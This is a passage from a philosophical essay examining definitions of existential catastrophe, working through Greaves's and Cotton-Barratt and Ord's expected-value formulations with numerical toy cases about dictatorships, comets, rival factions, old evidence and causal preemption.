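Another way to exclude the road crossing is to count only losses that are intrinsic to an event, meaning part of the event itself. Greaves illustrates this with the Boxing Day tsunami of 2004, which was a catastrophe, and not merely the cause of one, partly because the deaths are part of what people mean by "the tsunami". Helping somebody across a road includes nothing terrible, so by this test the act would have caused an existential catastrophe without being one.

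But this requirement also excludes the standard examples. When everyone dies in a comet impact, the deaths are part of the event, but most of the loss lies in the long future that never happens. In a takeover, too, most of the misery comes in later centuries. Greaves suspects that the requirement may fail even for ordinary catastrophes. The damage that COVID-19 did to education, the economy and culture over several years arguably counts towards how bad the pandemic was, although it came after the deaths.

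Someone could try to save the requirement by treating the dictatorship as one long event that lasts for the rest of history, so that all of its misery is intrinsic to it. But the event would then be the whole dictatorship, while people would want to prevent the takeover. The same move is much less plausible for extinction, because the comet impact would have to last for as long as humanity might otherwise have survived.

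A better option is to define "bringing about" a loss more strictly. Greaves suggests requiring the chain of causes to be reasonably predictable, or robust enough that small changes in the starting conditions would not break it. A comet impact leads robustly to extinction, but if crossing a road leads to disaster, crossing slightly more slowly might have led to a very different century. The two tests can give different results. In Secret lock-in, the regime's technology makes its permanence robust, but the public can't predict it.

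Greaves thinks that adding such a condition leads towards an ex ante definition. Predictability comes in degrees, so the definition would have to specify how probable the loss must be. It would also be odd to exclude a 40% chance of extinction as too unpredictable but include a 60% chance of an outcome only just bad enough to qualify. The natural way to account for both the size and the probability of a loss is to multiply them, which gives expected value.

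One possible compromise is to call an event an existential catastrophe only if it was likely to destroy most of the future's value *and* actually did so. This would exclude both the road crossing and the failed takeover, which is probably closest to how most people would describe these cases. But the definition still depends on probabilities, so the earlier questions about whose probabilities to use remain.

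### What "permanent" adds

Unlike her earlier versions, Greaves's preferred definition requires the loss of expected value to be *permanent*. She adds this requirement because of a case called *Short-lived astronomical suffering*. In it, a powerful sadist creates an enormous number of people in the 21st century, more than the expected total from 2200 onwards, and all of them live in unrelieved torture. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 things return to normal.

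If the future would have been worth 100 and this suffering is worth −100, the total is 0, the same as for extinction. If the definition omits the word "permanent", the sadist's act is therefore an existential catastrophe. Greaves doesn't deny that it would be as bad as one. She argues that the dangers people worry about would lower the value of the whole future, and that a narrower definition would help to focus attention on them. But that definition would be less simple and apply less broadly.

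The word excludes the case only on one reading. Seen from the 2020s, the loss never goes away, because the history of the world will always contain the torture. Greaves therefore considers looking only at the value of the future from some time *t* onwards, and asking whether a large fraction of it is lost for every *t*. In the notation of the earlier formula, the condition is

**E[V from t] − E[V from t after C] > α(E[V from t] − E[V from t after X])**

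for every time *t* in humanity's possible future. After 2200 the sadist's act makes no difference, so the left side is zero and the loss isn't permanent. The condition assumes that the value of a history divides into the values of its periods, which someone who cares about the shape of history as a whole may not accept.

Requiring the loss to hold at every later time is also very strict. Suppose humanity would otherwise flourish for a million years, with equal value in each year, but a dictatorship cuts that value to a tenth for the first 600,000 years and is then certain to fall. The takeover destroys 54% of the future's value, but the loss doesn't count as permanent because it stops when the regime falls.

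The word "permanent" may again make an event's status depend on what happens afterwards, as the ex post definition does. If a loss is permanent only when nobody ever reverses it, the takeover in *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch* stops being an existential catastrophe once people overthrow the regime. This oddity led Cotton-Barratt and Ord to stop defining existential catastrophe by a permanent loss of potential.

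We can avoid this by using the same probabilities for every *t*, namely those that result from imaging on the takeover. Under these probabilities, each later century has only a 1% chance of being free of the regime, or less if it comes before the overthrow. The expected loss is therefore large for every *t*, even if people later escape. On this reading, "permanent" describes how the loss is spread over the future that people could expect, not how long their prospects in fact stay poor. The word then sounds odd for near misses, because a two-week crisis with a 60% chance of extinction would involve a "permanent" loss of expected value that ended after two weeks. But Greaves needs this reading to describe the regime's rise and fall as an existential catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe.

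## When the catastrophe happens

A definition that tracks probabilities over time dates a catastrophe to the moment when expected value falls. In Secret lock-in, that moment comes when the public discovers the takeover if the definition uses the public's credences or evidence, and when the takeover happens if it uses objective chances. Definitions that use conditioning or imaging instead start with an event that already has a date, such as the takeover, and test whether supposing it lowers expected value relative to somebody's evidence at a chosen time. Whether the event counts as a catastrophe can depend on which time is chosen.

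### Events that everyone already knows about

Greaves imagines that a permanent totalitarian lock-in occurred in 2010, that everyone has known about it since, and that someone asks in 2023 whether it was an existential catastrophe. Given the evidence in 2023, the lock-in already has a probability of 1, so supposing that it happened leaves the expected value at 10, whether by conditioning or by imaging. Under the expected-value definition, the lock-in is therefore not an existential catastrophe relative to 2023, even though it ruined the future. Greaves calls this the "problem of old catastrophes".

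The problem largely remains even if nobody is ever completely certain. If the evidence gives the lock-in a probability of 99.9%, expected value is 10.09, and supposing that the lock-in happens lowers it by less than 1%. Some philosophers would also reject the premise that nobody is ever completely certain. In *E = K, but what about R?*, Williamson defends the view that a person's evidence is everything they know, which gives every known fact a probability of 1.

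Greaves has two replies. The first is that an event's status depends on when it is evaluated. It may be false in 2023 that the lock-in *is* an existential catastrophe, but whether it *was* one depends on the evidence people had before it happened, or before anything had determined that it would. If that evidence gave it a probability of 10%, the lock-in lowered expected value from 91 to 10 and easily qualifies. The second is that philosophers of science face a problem of the same form, the problem of old evidence. She argues that it must have some adequate solution, and that a similar solution will work for old catastrophes even if nobody yet knows what it is.

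### Old evidence

On the standard Bayesian account, evidence E confirms a hypothesis H if H is more probable given E than it was without it. Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, pointed out that facts people already know can then confirm nothing. His main example is an anomaly in the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers had established more than half a century before Einstein showed in 1915 that his new theory of gravity explained it. Other physicists found this argument for the theory enormously forceful. But by 1915 the anomaly had a probability of 1, with or without the theory, so

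**P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E) = P(H) × 1 / 1 = P(H).**

*On the Origins of Old Evidence* (Eva and Hartmann 2019) reports that philosophers have proposed many solutions to the problem of old evidence but agree on none. This makes Greaves's second reply less reassuring, especially since some of the solutions don't apply to catastrophes.

The most obvious solution is to use earlier probabilities. Someone who tosses a coin three times and gets two heads uses the probability that this result had before the tosses. But Glymour observes that no single event established the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Le Verrier calculated it in the middle of the nineteenth century, Newcomb got a substantially higher figure around 1890, and Doolittle confirmed Newcomb's figure by a different method in 1912. Similarly, it is harder to identify a moment just before the catastrophe when a regime consolidates power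 over thirty years than when a coup succeeds in an afternoon.

Glymour also asks how far back a scientist should go, since people in an earlier period may have had other beliefs that distort the comparison. The same question arises for old catastrophes, though Greaves doesn't discuss it. Suppose that in 1900, before anyone had thought of the regime's technology, the evidence implied only a 10% chance that any world dictatorship would be permanent. Relative to that evidence, expected value falls only from about 100 to 91 conditional on a takeover, so the 2010 takeover doesn't count as an existential catastrophe. Evaluating the takeover too early therefore gives the wrong verdict, as does evaluating it too late.

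Colin Howson once defended another solution, which is to ask what people would believe if they didn't know the old evidence. Eva and Hartmann quote Ellery Eells's objection that knowing the evidence may once have saved someone's life, so that without it they would be dead. The difficulty is at least as serious for a lock-in. By 2023 people have lived under the regime for thirteen years, and much of what they know about their society is evidence that it exists. If they set aside their knowledge of the lock-in but kept the rest, they would still be almost certain that it had happened.

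Daniel Garber's influential proposal is that Einstein's theory was confirmed by the discovery, in 1915, that it implied the anomaly, and not by the anomaly itself. Eva and Hartmann find faults in each version they examine, and Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that no solution of this type can succeed. Even a successful one would be of little use here, because it would replace an old fact with a new discovery. The catastrophe would then be something people learned in 2023, and the imaging definition was supposed to avoid counting discoveries as catastrophes.

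The solution that carries over best comes from Climenhaga (2023), in *Epistemic probabilities are degrees of support, not degrees of (rational) belief*. In his example, Clark draws a white ball from an urn of three balls. Only afterwards does he learn that a coin toss had selected the urn from two, one with a single white ball and one with two. The probability of drawing white was 1/3 from the first urn and 2/3 from the second, so the probability that he has the first is

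(1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3) = 1/3.

This is clearly the right answer. But Clark already knew the ball was white when he first heard about the two urns, so if the 1/3 and 2/3 were his degrees of belief at that point, both should have been 1. Climenhaga concludes that they are degrees of support, which hold between claims regardless of what anyone has learned or in what order.

Greaves's evidential probabilities come from a function of this kind, so there is always a fact about how probable the lock-in is on a body of evidence that doesn't include it. But the function doesn't determine which body of evidence to use. The choice is easy for Clark, and for the lock-in the natural choice is what people knew shortly before it happened, which brings back Greaves's first reply. Objective chances don't require this choice, because the chances in 2009 are the same no matter who asks about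 them or when.

### Catastrophes that people expect

Even the evidence from just before an event can give the wrong verdict, because people may already have expected the event. Greaves notes the extreme case, in which a bad outcome is so close to certain that it is nearly the status quo and therefore isn't an existential catastrophe. Neither she nor Cotton-Barratt and Ord work out the cases in between, but they follow from the formula. With a flourishing future worth 100 and a permanent dictatorship worth 10, the loss depends on the prior probability of the lock-in as follows:

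| Prior probability of lock-in | Expected value before | Loss when it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91 | 89% |
| 50% | 55 | 82% |
| 80% | 28 | 64% |
| 90% | 19 | 47% |
| 99% | 10.9 | 8% |
| 100% | 10 | 0% |

At a threshold of one half, the lock-in counts as an existential catastrophe only if its prior probability was below about 89%. The regime and people's lives under it are the same in every row. The bottom row, where the probability has reached 1, is the old catastrophe of 2010.

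Extinction, by contrast, counts as an existential catastrophe however strongly people expect it, as long as they aren't certain, because it removes all the expected value that remains. On the eve of a comet impact that the evidence makes 99.9% probable, expected value is 0.1, and the impact reduces it to zero. Prior expectation is a problem for the outcomes that people survive, which were the reason for looking beyond extinction.

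One could defend these verdicts by saying that most of the value has already gone when a lock-in is 90% probable. If the probability was once 10%, expected value has fallen from 91 to 19, a loss of 79%, and the catastrophe was whatever caused that fall. This is a good defence if the probabilities are objective chances. For example, if a rigged election raised the chance of a lock-in from 10% to 90%, the catastrophe was the election rather than the later takeover.

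The defence doesn't work for evidential probabilities with imaging. Suppose that in 2009 a newspaper obtains and publishes the plotters' plans, and the probability of a lock-in, given the public's evidence, rises from 10% to 90%. Publishing the plans isn't a catastrophe, because it doesn't cause the coup. When the coup comes, it removes only 47% of expected value relative to the evidence just before it. So if each event is judged by the evidence just before it, no existential catastrophe happens, though one would have happened if the newspaper had found nothing. Greaves doesn't discuss this result, but she can avoid it by evaluating the coup relative to the evidence before the leak. The right time is then somewhere between the distant past and the moment just before the event, and her definition has no rule for finding it.

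A more radical fix would be to compare humanity's prospects with and without the lock-in. If humanity would certainly flourish without the lock-in, then it lowers humanity's prospects from 100 to 10, a 90% loss regardless of what anyone expected. The comparison also works in 2023, if we imagine that the 2010 takeover had failed.

Neither paper proposes this repair, and it has a serious drawback. Suppose some development has a 1% chance of raising the value of the future from 10 to 100. Expected value is 10.9, and if the development fails, as everyone expected, expected value drops by 8%. Under the repaired definition, the failure counts as a 90% loss and an existential catastrophe, as does the failure of any other unlikely development with a large enough potential gain. Cotton-Barratt and Ord see the same fault in Bostrom's definition, which they say measures humanity against the most optimistic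 potential it could reach, so that failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe.

### Losses that come in steps

The election removed most of the expected value at once, but the chance of a lock-in can also rise in stages. Suppose it rises from 10% to 55%, then to 80%, 92% and finally 100%. Expected value falls from 91 to 50.5, 28, 17.2 and 10. No stage removes more than 45% of the remaining expected value, so if the threshold is one half, a permanent dictatorship can arrive without any stage counting as an existential catastrophe, even when the probabilities are objective chances.

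A longer decline can remove almost all expected value. If the world loses 37% of its remaining expected value each decade, 63 of the original 100 is left after one decade, about 40 after two, and about 1 after ten (0.63¹⁰ ≈ 0.0098). No single decade's loss comes close to one half. These examples aren't from the literature on the definition, but the arithmetic is general. Any loss short of a total one can come in steps too small to count as existential catastrophes, but extinction always involves at least one step that counts, because repeated halving never reaches zero.

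Greaves's definition in terms of chances says that a catastrophe occurs *between* an earlier and a later time, and it sets no limit on how far apart they are. The number of catastrophes in the century therefore depends on how one divides it:

| Length of each interval | Loss in each interval | Catastrophes at a 50% threshold | Catastrophes at a 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 37% | 0 | 0 |
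| 20 years | 60% | 5 | 0 |
| 50 years | 90.1% | 2 | 2 |
| 100 years | 99% | 1 | 1 |

If we also allow overlapping intervals, there are 55 that begin and end at the turn of a decade, and at the lower threshold a catastrophe occurs in 45 of them, though there were clearly not 45 catastrophes. We can sensibly use Greaves's wording to judge whether humanity lost most of its prospects between two given dates, but not to count catastrophes or date them precisely.

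Some writers would not call a gradual decline a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024) notes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that Toby Ord's *The Precipice* reserves the term for "a single decisive event" and excludes combinations of events that are bad in sum. Kasirzadeh thinks this overlooks a real possibility, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken institutions, markets and social trust until a modest shock sets off an irreversible collapse.

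In such a scenario, the worse the earlier damage, the less likely the final collapse is to meet the expected-value definition. Suppose the collapse leaves a future worth 10 instead of 100. If the earlier harms had already made it 80% probable, it removes 64% of the remaining expected value and meets the definition. If they had made it 90% probable, it removes 47% and doesn't.

A catastrophe that unfolds slowly may still be dated early. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord, who dates disasters with delayed effects, such as climate change, to the point of no return. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) quotes a similar remark from Bostrom's 2002 paper, that an erosion of human values might take a long time to play out, while choices made in the near term settle whether it happens. If there is such a choice, then judged by objective chances,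 the catastrophe happens when that choice is made, just as an asteroid catastrophe happens at the collision that set the asteroid's course. But if the chance of a good future keeps falling by 37% a decade, there is no point of no return.

A cumulative rule would count the decline as an existential catastrophe. It would add up losses from a fixed starting point and date the catastrophe to when they exceed half the initial expected value. In the example this happens in the second decade, when expected value falls from 63 to 40. But this loss of 23 points is smaller than the first decade's loss of 37. The rule can also make a trivial event the existential catastrophe, such as a minor diplomatic quarrel that lowers expected value from 50.1 to 49.9.

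The rule must also say what happens after the total passes one half. If only the first crossing counts, extinction in the tenth decade is not an existential catastrophe. Neither is losing the last hope of escaping a dictatorship, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord want to count as a second catastrophe. If the total resets to zero after each crossing, there are catastrophes in the second, fourth, sixth, eighth and tenth decades. Someone who started measuring ten years later would put them in the third, fifth, seventh and ninth instead. For gradual losses like this, it seems better to state how much expected value humanity lost over a given period than to single out one step as the catastrophe.

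### A fraction of what is left

The decline of 37% a decade also shows how misleading a fraction can be about the size of a loss. The first decade removes 37 of the original 100 but doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, while extinction at the end of the century would remove only the last 1 and count in full. The formula measures each loss as a fraction of what immediate extinction would remove, and that amount shrinks both as the future gets worse and as humanity uses it up.

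As an extreme case, suppose that all life has a natural end which nobody can postpone, and that a comet kills everyone one day earlier. The comet removes one day of value, which is all that immediate extinction would remove at that point. The fraction lost is therefore 100%, and the impact is as much an existential catastrophe as one that happened today. This follows from the formula, though neither Greaves nor Cotton-Barratt and Ord mention it. The only extinction that does not count is one that comes exactly at the natural end, because the value it removes and the value immediate extinction would remove are then both zero.

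The result affects Cotton-Barratt and Ord's own Example A. They want the catastrophe to be the totalitarian regime's arrival, not the supervolcanic eruption that ends it. Under their definition, the arrival is a catastrophe, but so is the eruption if life under the regime had any positive value, because the eruption removes all the value that remained.

The word "premature" does not solve this problem on its own. Bostrom's 2013 definition refers to premature extinction, and Greaves explains why a definition based on extinction needs the word. The universe will eventually become unable to support life, so humanity will go extinct at some point, and only an early extinction can be a catastrophe. But an extinction that comes one day early is still premature, so the definition would also need a threshold for how early the extinction must be. The word also applies only to extinction, and a dictatorship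 that seizes power on the last day removes 90% of the remaining value without making anyone extinct. Requiring the loss to be permanent, as Greaves does, does not help either, because both losses last for all the time that remains.

One way to make "premature" precise is to compare the loss with the value of humanity's whole history, including the past. Losing only the last day would then be negligible. But if humanity could flourish equally for a million years, extinction in the year 600,000 would destroy only 40% of the total value. If the threshold is half the total, this extinction would not count as an existential catastrophe, even though it would destroy 400,000 good years.

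An absolute threshold would count any event that removes more than a fixed amount of expected value, say 50 on the usual scale. This also excludes the last day, and it treats losses of the same size alike whenever they happen. But scales of value have no natural unit, so the 50 has to be half the value of some reference future, which somebody has to choose. The choice can also go out of date. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, makes this objection to definitions of a global catastrophe that use a fixed sum of money. The world economy had grown by a factor of about 2.5 in twenty years, so a loss of ten trillion dollars was proportionally 2.5 times as large at the start of that period. Similarly, if settling other planets raised expected value from 100 to 10,000, a setback that removed half of one percent of it would reach the threshold of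 50.

When prospects are poor, the absolute threshold excludes too much. Under a permanent dictatorship worth 10, no further loss can reach the threshold of 50, so the extinction of everyone alive would not count. A threshold of 5 would count that extinction and still exclude the last day, but it would also count an event that destroyed 6% of a flourishing world's future as an existential catastrophe.

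## Which event counts as the catastrophe

A permanent dictatorship has many causes, including the coup, the technology that protects the regime and the chance meeting of the dictator's parents. Under the expected-value definition, each of these events counts as an existential catastrophe if it removes more than the threshold fraction of expected value by itself. A single disaster can therefore include several existential catastrophes, or none.

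### A regime and then a volcano

In Example A, Cotton-Barratt and Ord want to count the regime's arrival as the catastrophe, rather than the supervolcanic eruption that ends agriculture and kills everyone thousands of years later. But the eruption also counts under the expected-value definition, unless life under the regime had no value or negative value.

Suppose the future's expected value is 100 before the regime arrives and 2 afterwards, because life under the regime is grim and will end early. The regime's arrival removes 98% of expected value. By the eve of the eruption, perhaps 1 is left, and the eruption removes all of it.

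Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept two catastrophes in Example B, so perhaps they could accept two here. To single out the arrival, they could rank the qualifying events by loss of expected value, which was 98 for the arrival and 1 for the eruption. They could also judge both events from a single moment before the regime existed. Neither method is in their report, but the imaging definition allows the second because it leaves the time of evaluation open.

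Suppose that at this earlier moment the regime has a 10% chance of arising, and a flourishing civilisation would have enough stored food to survive the eruption. Expected value is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 2 = 90.2. If we assume that the volcano erupts, only the second term changes, so expected value falls by at most 0.2. If we assume instead that the regime arises, expected value falls by 88.2, or about 98%, so only the regime's arrival counts. If a comet that nobody could survive had ended the regime instead, the comet would probably count as well. That seems right, because from the earlier moment the comet also threatened a flourishing future.

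### One takeover, two descriptions

The arrival and the eruption are clearly separate events. But even a single event can get different verdicts depending on how people describe it, because imaging works on a proposition and one event makes many propositions true.

Take Secret lock-in, where only the regime's inner core knows that its power is permanent. Suppose that a flourishing future was certain before the takeover, and that afterwards the public's evidence gives a 10% probability that the regime is permanent. Imaging then gives these results:

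| What one supposes | Expected value before | Expected value after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takeover | 100 | 91 | 9% |
| A takeover that is permanent | 100 | 10 | 90% |
| People find evidence that it is permanent | 91 | 91 | 0% |

At a threshold of one half, Greaves's definition counts the takeover as the catastrophe only if the takeover is described as permanent. If the description leaves out its permanence, no existential catastrophe ever happens in Secret lock-in.

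The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) discusses a similar puzzle. Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. If she would otherwise have paid for the same cake, it seems wrong to blame the theft for her illness. On one theory, due to Lewis, there were two events in the shop, one essentially a theft and the other essentially Suzy's getting a coconut cake, and only the second made her ill. Similarly, there may have been two events in a permanent takeover, one essentially a takeover, which could have been temporary, and the other essentially a permanent takeover. Only the second would then be an existential catastrophe.

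Other philosophers, including Jonathan Schaffer, build a contrast into every causal claim. Suzy's stealing the cake *rather than leaving empty-handed* made her ill, but her stealing it *rather than paying for it* did not. Similarly, a takeover rather than no takeover caused a loss of 9, and a permanent takeover rather than a temporary one caused a loss of 90. Both figures are then correct, but someone still has to specify which contrast matters.

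The fuller description is the obvious one to use, but it needs a limit on what it can include. If it can include how things turn out, it could also cover "helping somebody across a road and so starting a chain of events that ends in a permanent dictatorship". Expected value falls to 10 if we suppose that this happens, so the road crossing becomes an existential catastrophe after all.

Theories of causation give a reason to rule out such descriptions. A cause must be distinct from its effect, so neither can be part of the other or imply it. For example, saying "hello" loudly requires saying "hello", but saying "hello" doesn't cause saying it loudly. Fenton-Glynn, in *Probabilistic Actual Causation*, similarly requires that the states in a causal model have no logical connection with one another. A takeover described as permanent implies that humanity never escapes, so it cannot cause humanity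 never to escape.

A possible rule, which neither Greaves nor Cotton-Barratt and Ord state, is to describe the event by everything true of it when it happens, whether or not anyone knows it, and to leave out what follows. The event in Secret lock-in is then a takeover by a regime with a particular technology. The description leaves out the takeover's permanence, which is an effect of the technology, but expected value still falls to 10. The road crossing remains harmless, because people know far too little about the rest of the world to learn anything about a dictator born decades later, even from an exact record of every footstep.

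The rule still needs a boundary between the event and its circumstances. If the plotters install their technology during the coup, it is part of the takeover. But if somebody installed it ten years earlier for another purpose, it is part of the background and the public's evidence doesn't reveal it, so supposing that the takeover occurs gives an expected value of 91 again. It is hard to believe that the installation date decides whether the takeover ruined the future. One could add such hidden circumstances to the description of the event, but the more one adds, the less the result depends on anybody's evidence and the closer it comes to being based on objective chance.

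Greaves's version of the chance reading compares expected value at two times and mentions no event. Expected value falls from 100 to 10 between the morning and the evening of the coup, however anyone describes the coup. But thousands of other things happened that day, and somebody who wants to know which of them was the catastrophe must still choose. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's own wording also requires an event that causes the loss. The chances themselves depend on how the world is described, since a theory of politics that left out the technology would give a 90% chance of escape.

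### Two factions

Sometimes a disaster has a cause and also a backup. Suppose that faction A has an even chance of seizing permanent power. If it fails, faction B will try, with a 90% chance of success. Expected value is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100) = 14.5.

If A succeeds, expected value falls to 10, a loss of 31%, so A's takeover is not an existential catastrophe at a threshold of one half. If A fails, expected value rises to 19, and B's success then removes 47%, so B's takeover doesn't count either. A permanent dictatorship is 95% likely, yet neither faction's takeover would count as an existential catastrophe. This case is not in the literature on the definition, but the result follows from the formula.

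One reason is that people already expected a dictatorship. Comparing the future with and without the event solved that problem for a single regime, but it does not solve it here. Without A's takeover, the future would have been worth 19, because B might have succeeded instead. The takeover therefore reduces the future's value by only 9. If B were certain to succeed, A's takeover would not reduce it at all.

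Philosophers call this pattern preemption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two assassins who both take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing this, holds back. The first assassin plainly caused the death, although the dictator would have died anyway. Lewis solves this by tracing a chain of dependence. The death depends on the bullet in mid-flight, because by then the second assassin has already given up, and the bullet depends on the first assassin's taking aim.

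A cause can make its effect less likely. *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example in which Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and breaks it. She hits half the time, and Billy hits 90% of the time. Billy plans to throw only if Suzy doesn't, but there is a 10% chance that he won't keep to his plan. If Suzy had not thrown, the chance of a broken bottle would have been 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Her throw lowered it to 54.5%.

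The same thing can happen with the factions. Suppose B is alone at first, with a 90% chance of success, so expected value is 19. Then A, a weaker faction nobody had heard of, marches on the capital, which frightens B's members into disbanding for good. A has an even chance of winning, so expected value rises to 55. When A wins, expected value falls to 10. A's victory is now an existential catastrophe, with a loss of 82%. But A's march raised expected value by 36, more than all the value humanity could expect before, so by Greaves's standard the march was an existential eucatastrophe.

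This is correct as a guide to action, because anyone who could have stopped the march, but not B, should have let it go ahead. It sounds absurd because the march led to the dictatorship.

The usual remedy in recent theories of causation is to hold the backup's inaction fixed. If Suzy had not thrown *and Billy had still not thrown*, the bottle would almost certainly have survived. For the original two factions, this means supposing that B never takes power, whatever happens to A. A's takeover then lowers the value of the future from 100 to 10, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. But that loss of 90 doesn't help someone decide how much to spend on stopping A alone, which raises expected value by only 9, from 10 to 19. Raising it by 90 would require stopping both factions.

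Overdetermination occurs when two causes both run to completion and either alone would have produced the outcome. Suppose two unseen comets hit Earth at the same moment, and either would have killed everyone. Comparing the outcome with and without each comet shows no loss from either, because the other would still have hit. Imaging relative to people's evidence beforehand shows a loss from both. People had no reason to expect either comet, so supposing either impact lowers expected value from almost 100 to 0. Although humanity goes extinct only once, both impacts are therefore existential catastrophes.

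### Shared blame and earlier causes

Counterfactual accounts of harm have the same trouble with backups. These accounts, which LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) describes as dominant, compare how well off a person is with how well off they would otherwise have been. Hanna's *Harm* (2015) sets out a version in which an event is harmful overall if the person is better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur. If B is certain to succeed whenever A fails, A's takeover does humanity no harm on this account.

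Derek Parfit suggested that several events can harm someone together even if none of them does so alone. Neil Feit turned this into a principle, under which the harm is done by the smallest group of events without which the person would have been better off. If B is certain to succeed after A, that group consists of A's takeover and B's formation, which together leave humanity worse off by 90. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, argue that Feit's version is fatally flawed, and they doubt that any appeal to plural harm can solve these problems satisfactorily. Daniel Immerman proposed a different account, called "Worse than Nothing". Risberg and Johansson (2025), in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, object that it fails when somebody performs several actions at once.

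Sharing the blame between the two factions has a drawback for the expected-value definition, because one of them never took power. But it correctly implies that saving the future required dealing with both.

A defender of the definition could instead blame whatever created the rivalry. Suppose a disputed election splits the army, and both factions form that night. Expected value falls from 100 to 14.5, a loss of 85.5%. The election was then the existential catastrophe, and A's takeover merely completed it. This works well if one event created both factions. If they formed separately, the result depends on what each added:

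| Order | First faction forms | Second faction forms |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 100 to 55 (a loss of 45%) | 55 to 14.5 (a loss of 74%) |
| B, then A | 100 to 19 (a loss of 81%) | 19 to 14.5 (a loss of 24%) |

In either order, B's formation is an existential catastrophe and A's is not. Yet if A wins, B never does anything and A rules the world forever, even though neither A's formation nor its takeover counts as an existential catastrophe.

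In a case from Fenton-Glynn, someone has wired a bomb to a Geiger counter, and a person sets it off by putting a lump of uranium beside the counter. A bystander with a more potent lump of thorium had decided to use it if the first person did nothing. The bystander's decision raised the chance of an explosion but did not cause the explosion, because the thorium never came near the counter. B's formation likewise raised the chance of a dictatorship without causing the dictatorship that arose. But it did cause the fall in humanity's prospects, which is the only effect the expected-value definition requires. The verdict on B is therefore consistent with the standard view of preemption, though people living under A's regime would find it a strange account of what went wrong.

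### When nothing happens

Some losses don't seem to involve an event. Greaves considers the case where humanity never settles space. She finds a fairly thick notion of an event natural, though not obligatory. On this notion, founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is an event, but never founding one is "a non-event in the literal sense". Settling space could then be an existential eucatastrophe without the failure to settle it being an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord share this preference because, they say, people think more naturally in terms of events than non-events.

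The formula doesn't contain this restriction. In probability theory, an "event" is any proposition that has a probability, so never settling space counts as an event too. Suppose that a future in space is worth 100, a future on Earth alone is worth 10, and settlement has an even chance. The expected value is 55, and it falls to 10 if we assume that settlement never happens, a loss of 82%. The chance version gives the same figure if settlement gradually becomes impossible over a thousand years in which nobody builds a ship. Because it compares only the beginning and end of that period, it would count the loss as a catastrophe even though no single event could be identified as the catastrophe.

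The restriction also excludes permanent stagnation, which can happen simply because a society carries on as before. People who use the term often want to include this. According to a comment in the Cotton-Barratt and Ord thread, the term usually covers a future in which humanity stops advancing for good, however well its billions of people live.

Some omissions have a date and somebody responsible, so excluding every omission would go too far. Lewis eventually allowed absences as causes, as when a gardener's failure to water the plants kills them. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the Queen didn't water the plants either, and they would have lived if she had, yet most people blame only the gardener. One explanation is that only the gardener's failure was abnormal.

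The expected-value definition draws a similar line without an extra rule, because it compares what happens with what was likely. Suppose that only a court ruling can stop a would-be dictator from taking permanent power. If the court is 95% likely to rule against him, expected value is 95.5, and the court's silence lowers it to 10, which is easily an existential catastrophe. If the judges are so timid that a ruling is only 5% likely, expected value is already 14.5, and their silence removes just 31% of it, which is too little to count. The judges have the same duty in both cases, and their silence leads to the same regime, so the definition tracks abnormality only in the statistical sense.

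Settling space has no deadline like the court's, unless some event closes off the opportunity. Greaves allows that an event that makes settlement much less likely could be an existential catastrophe even on the thick notion. With the figures above, a treaty that permanently banned settlement would qualify, but a thousand years in which nobody happened to settle space would not, although both leave humanity on Earth with a future worth 10.

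## Disagreement over probabilities and remote chances of vast value

People who disagree about whether an event was an existential catastrophe may differ in their values, their evidence or their views about what the same evidence supports. Greaves leaves open whether the evaluator in her definition is the individual speaker or humanity as a whole.

### Whose evidence decides

Suppose a dictatorship takes over a world that would otherwise certainly have flourished. Before the takeover, an engineer who had worked on the regime's technology had evidence that any takeover was 95% likely to be permanent. The public's evidence made permanence only 10% likely. Imaging on the takeover lowers expected value from 100 to 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 10 = 14.5 on the engineer's evidence, but only to 91 on the public's.

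If the speaker's evidence is what counts, the engineer is right to call the takeover an existential catastrophe, and a member of the public is right to deny it. They don't contradict each other, just as two people on the telephone don't when one says "it's raining here" and the other says "it isn't raining here". But they seem to have a real disagreement, which the engineer should be able to win by producing the plans. Even that might not work if the relevant evidence is what each speaker had before the takeover, as in Greaves's reply about old catastrophes, because the public didn't have the plans then.

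If the evidence belongs to humanity as a whole, the two speakers are talking about the same thing and one of them is wrong. But humanity's evidence could be everything that anybody knows or only what is widely known. Greaves seems to mean what is widely known, because she writes that permanence has a low probability on humanity's evidence in Secret lock-in, even though the regime's inner core knows about it. On this reading, a regime that hides its technology well enough can keep its takeover from counting as an existential catastrophe, unless the description of the event includes the technology.

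Pooling everyone's knowledge avoids this problem because the engineer's evidence then counts. But perhaps ten engineers each know one part of the system, and only the ten parts together show that the regime is permanent. The takeover is then a catastrophe relative to evidence that no single person has, and the evaluator resembles the well-informed outside observer in the Cotton-Barratt and Ord thread.

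### When the evidence permits several answers

People with the same evidence can also disagree. If the evidence permits several sets of probabilities, both sides may be reasonable, and there may be no determinate answer. There may also be no determinate answer if a single person's credence is a range rather than a precise figure.

Imprecise probabilities don't always make the verdict imprecise. Suppose the evidence permits two sets of probabilities, and any mixture of them:

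- On the optimistic set, the chance of a permanent dictatorship is 5% before the takeover, and the chance of escape after it is 50%. Expected value falls from 95.5 to 55, a loss of 42%.
- On the pessimistic set, the chance of a permanent dictatorship is 20% before the takeover, and the chance of escape after it is 30%. Expected value falls from 82 to 37, a loss of 55%.

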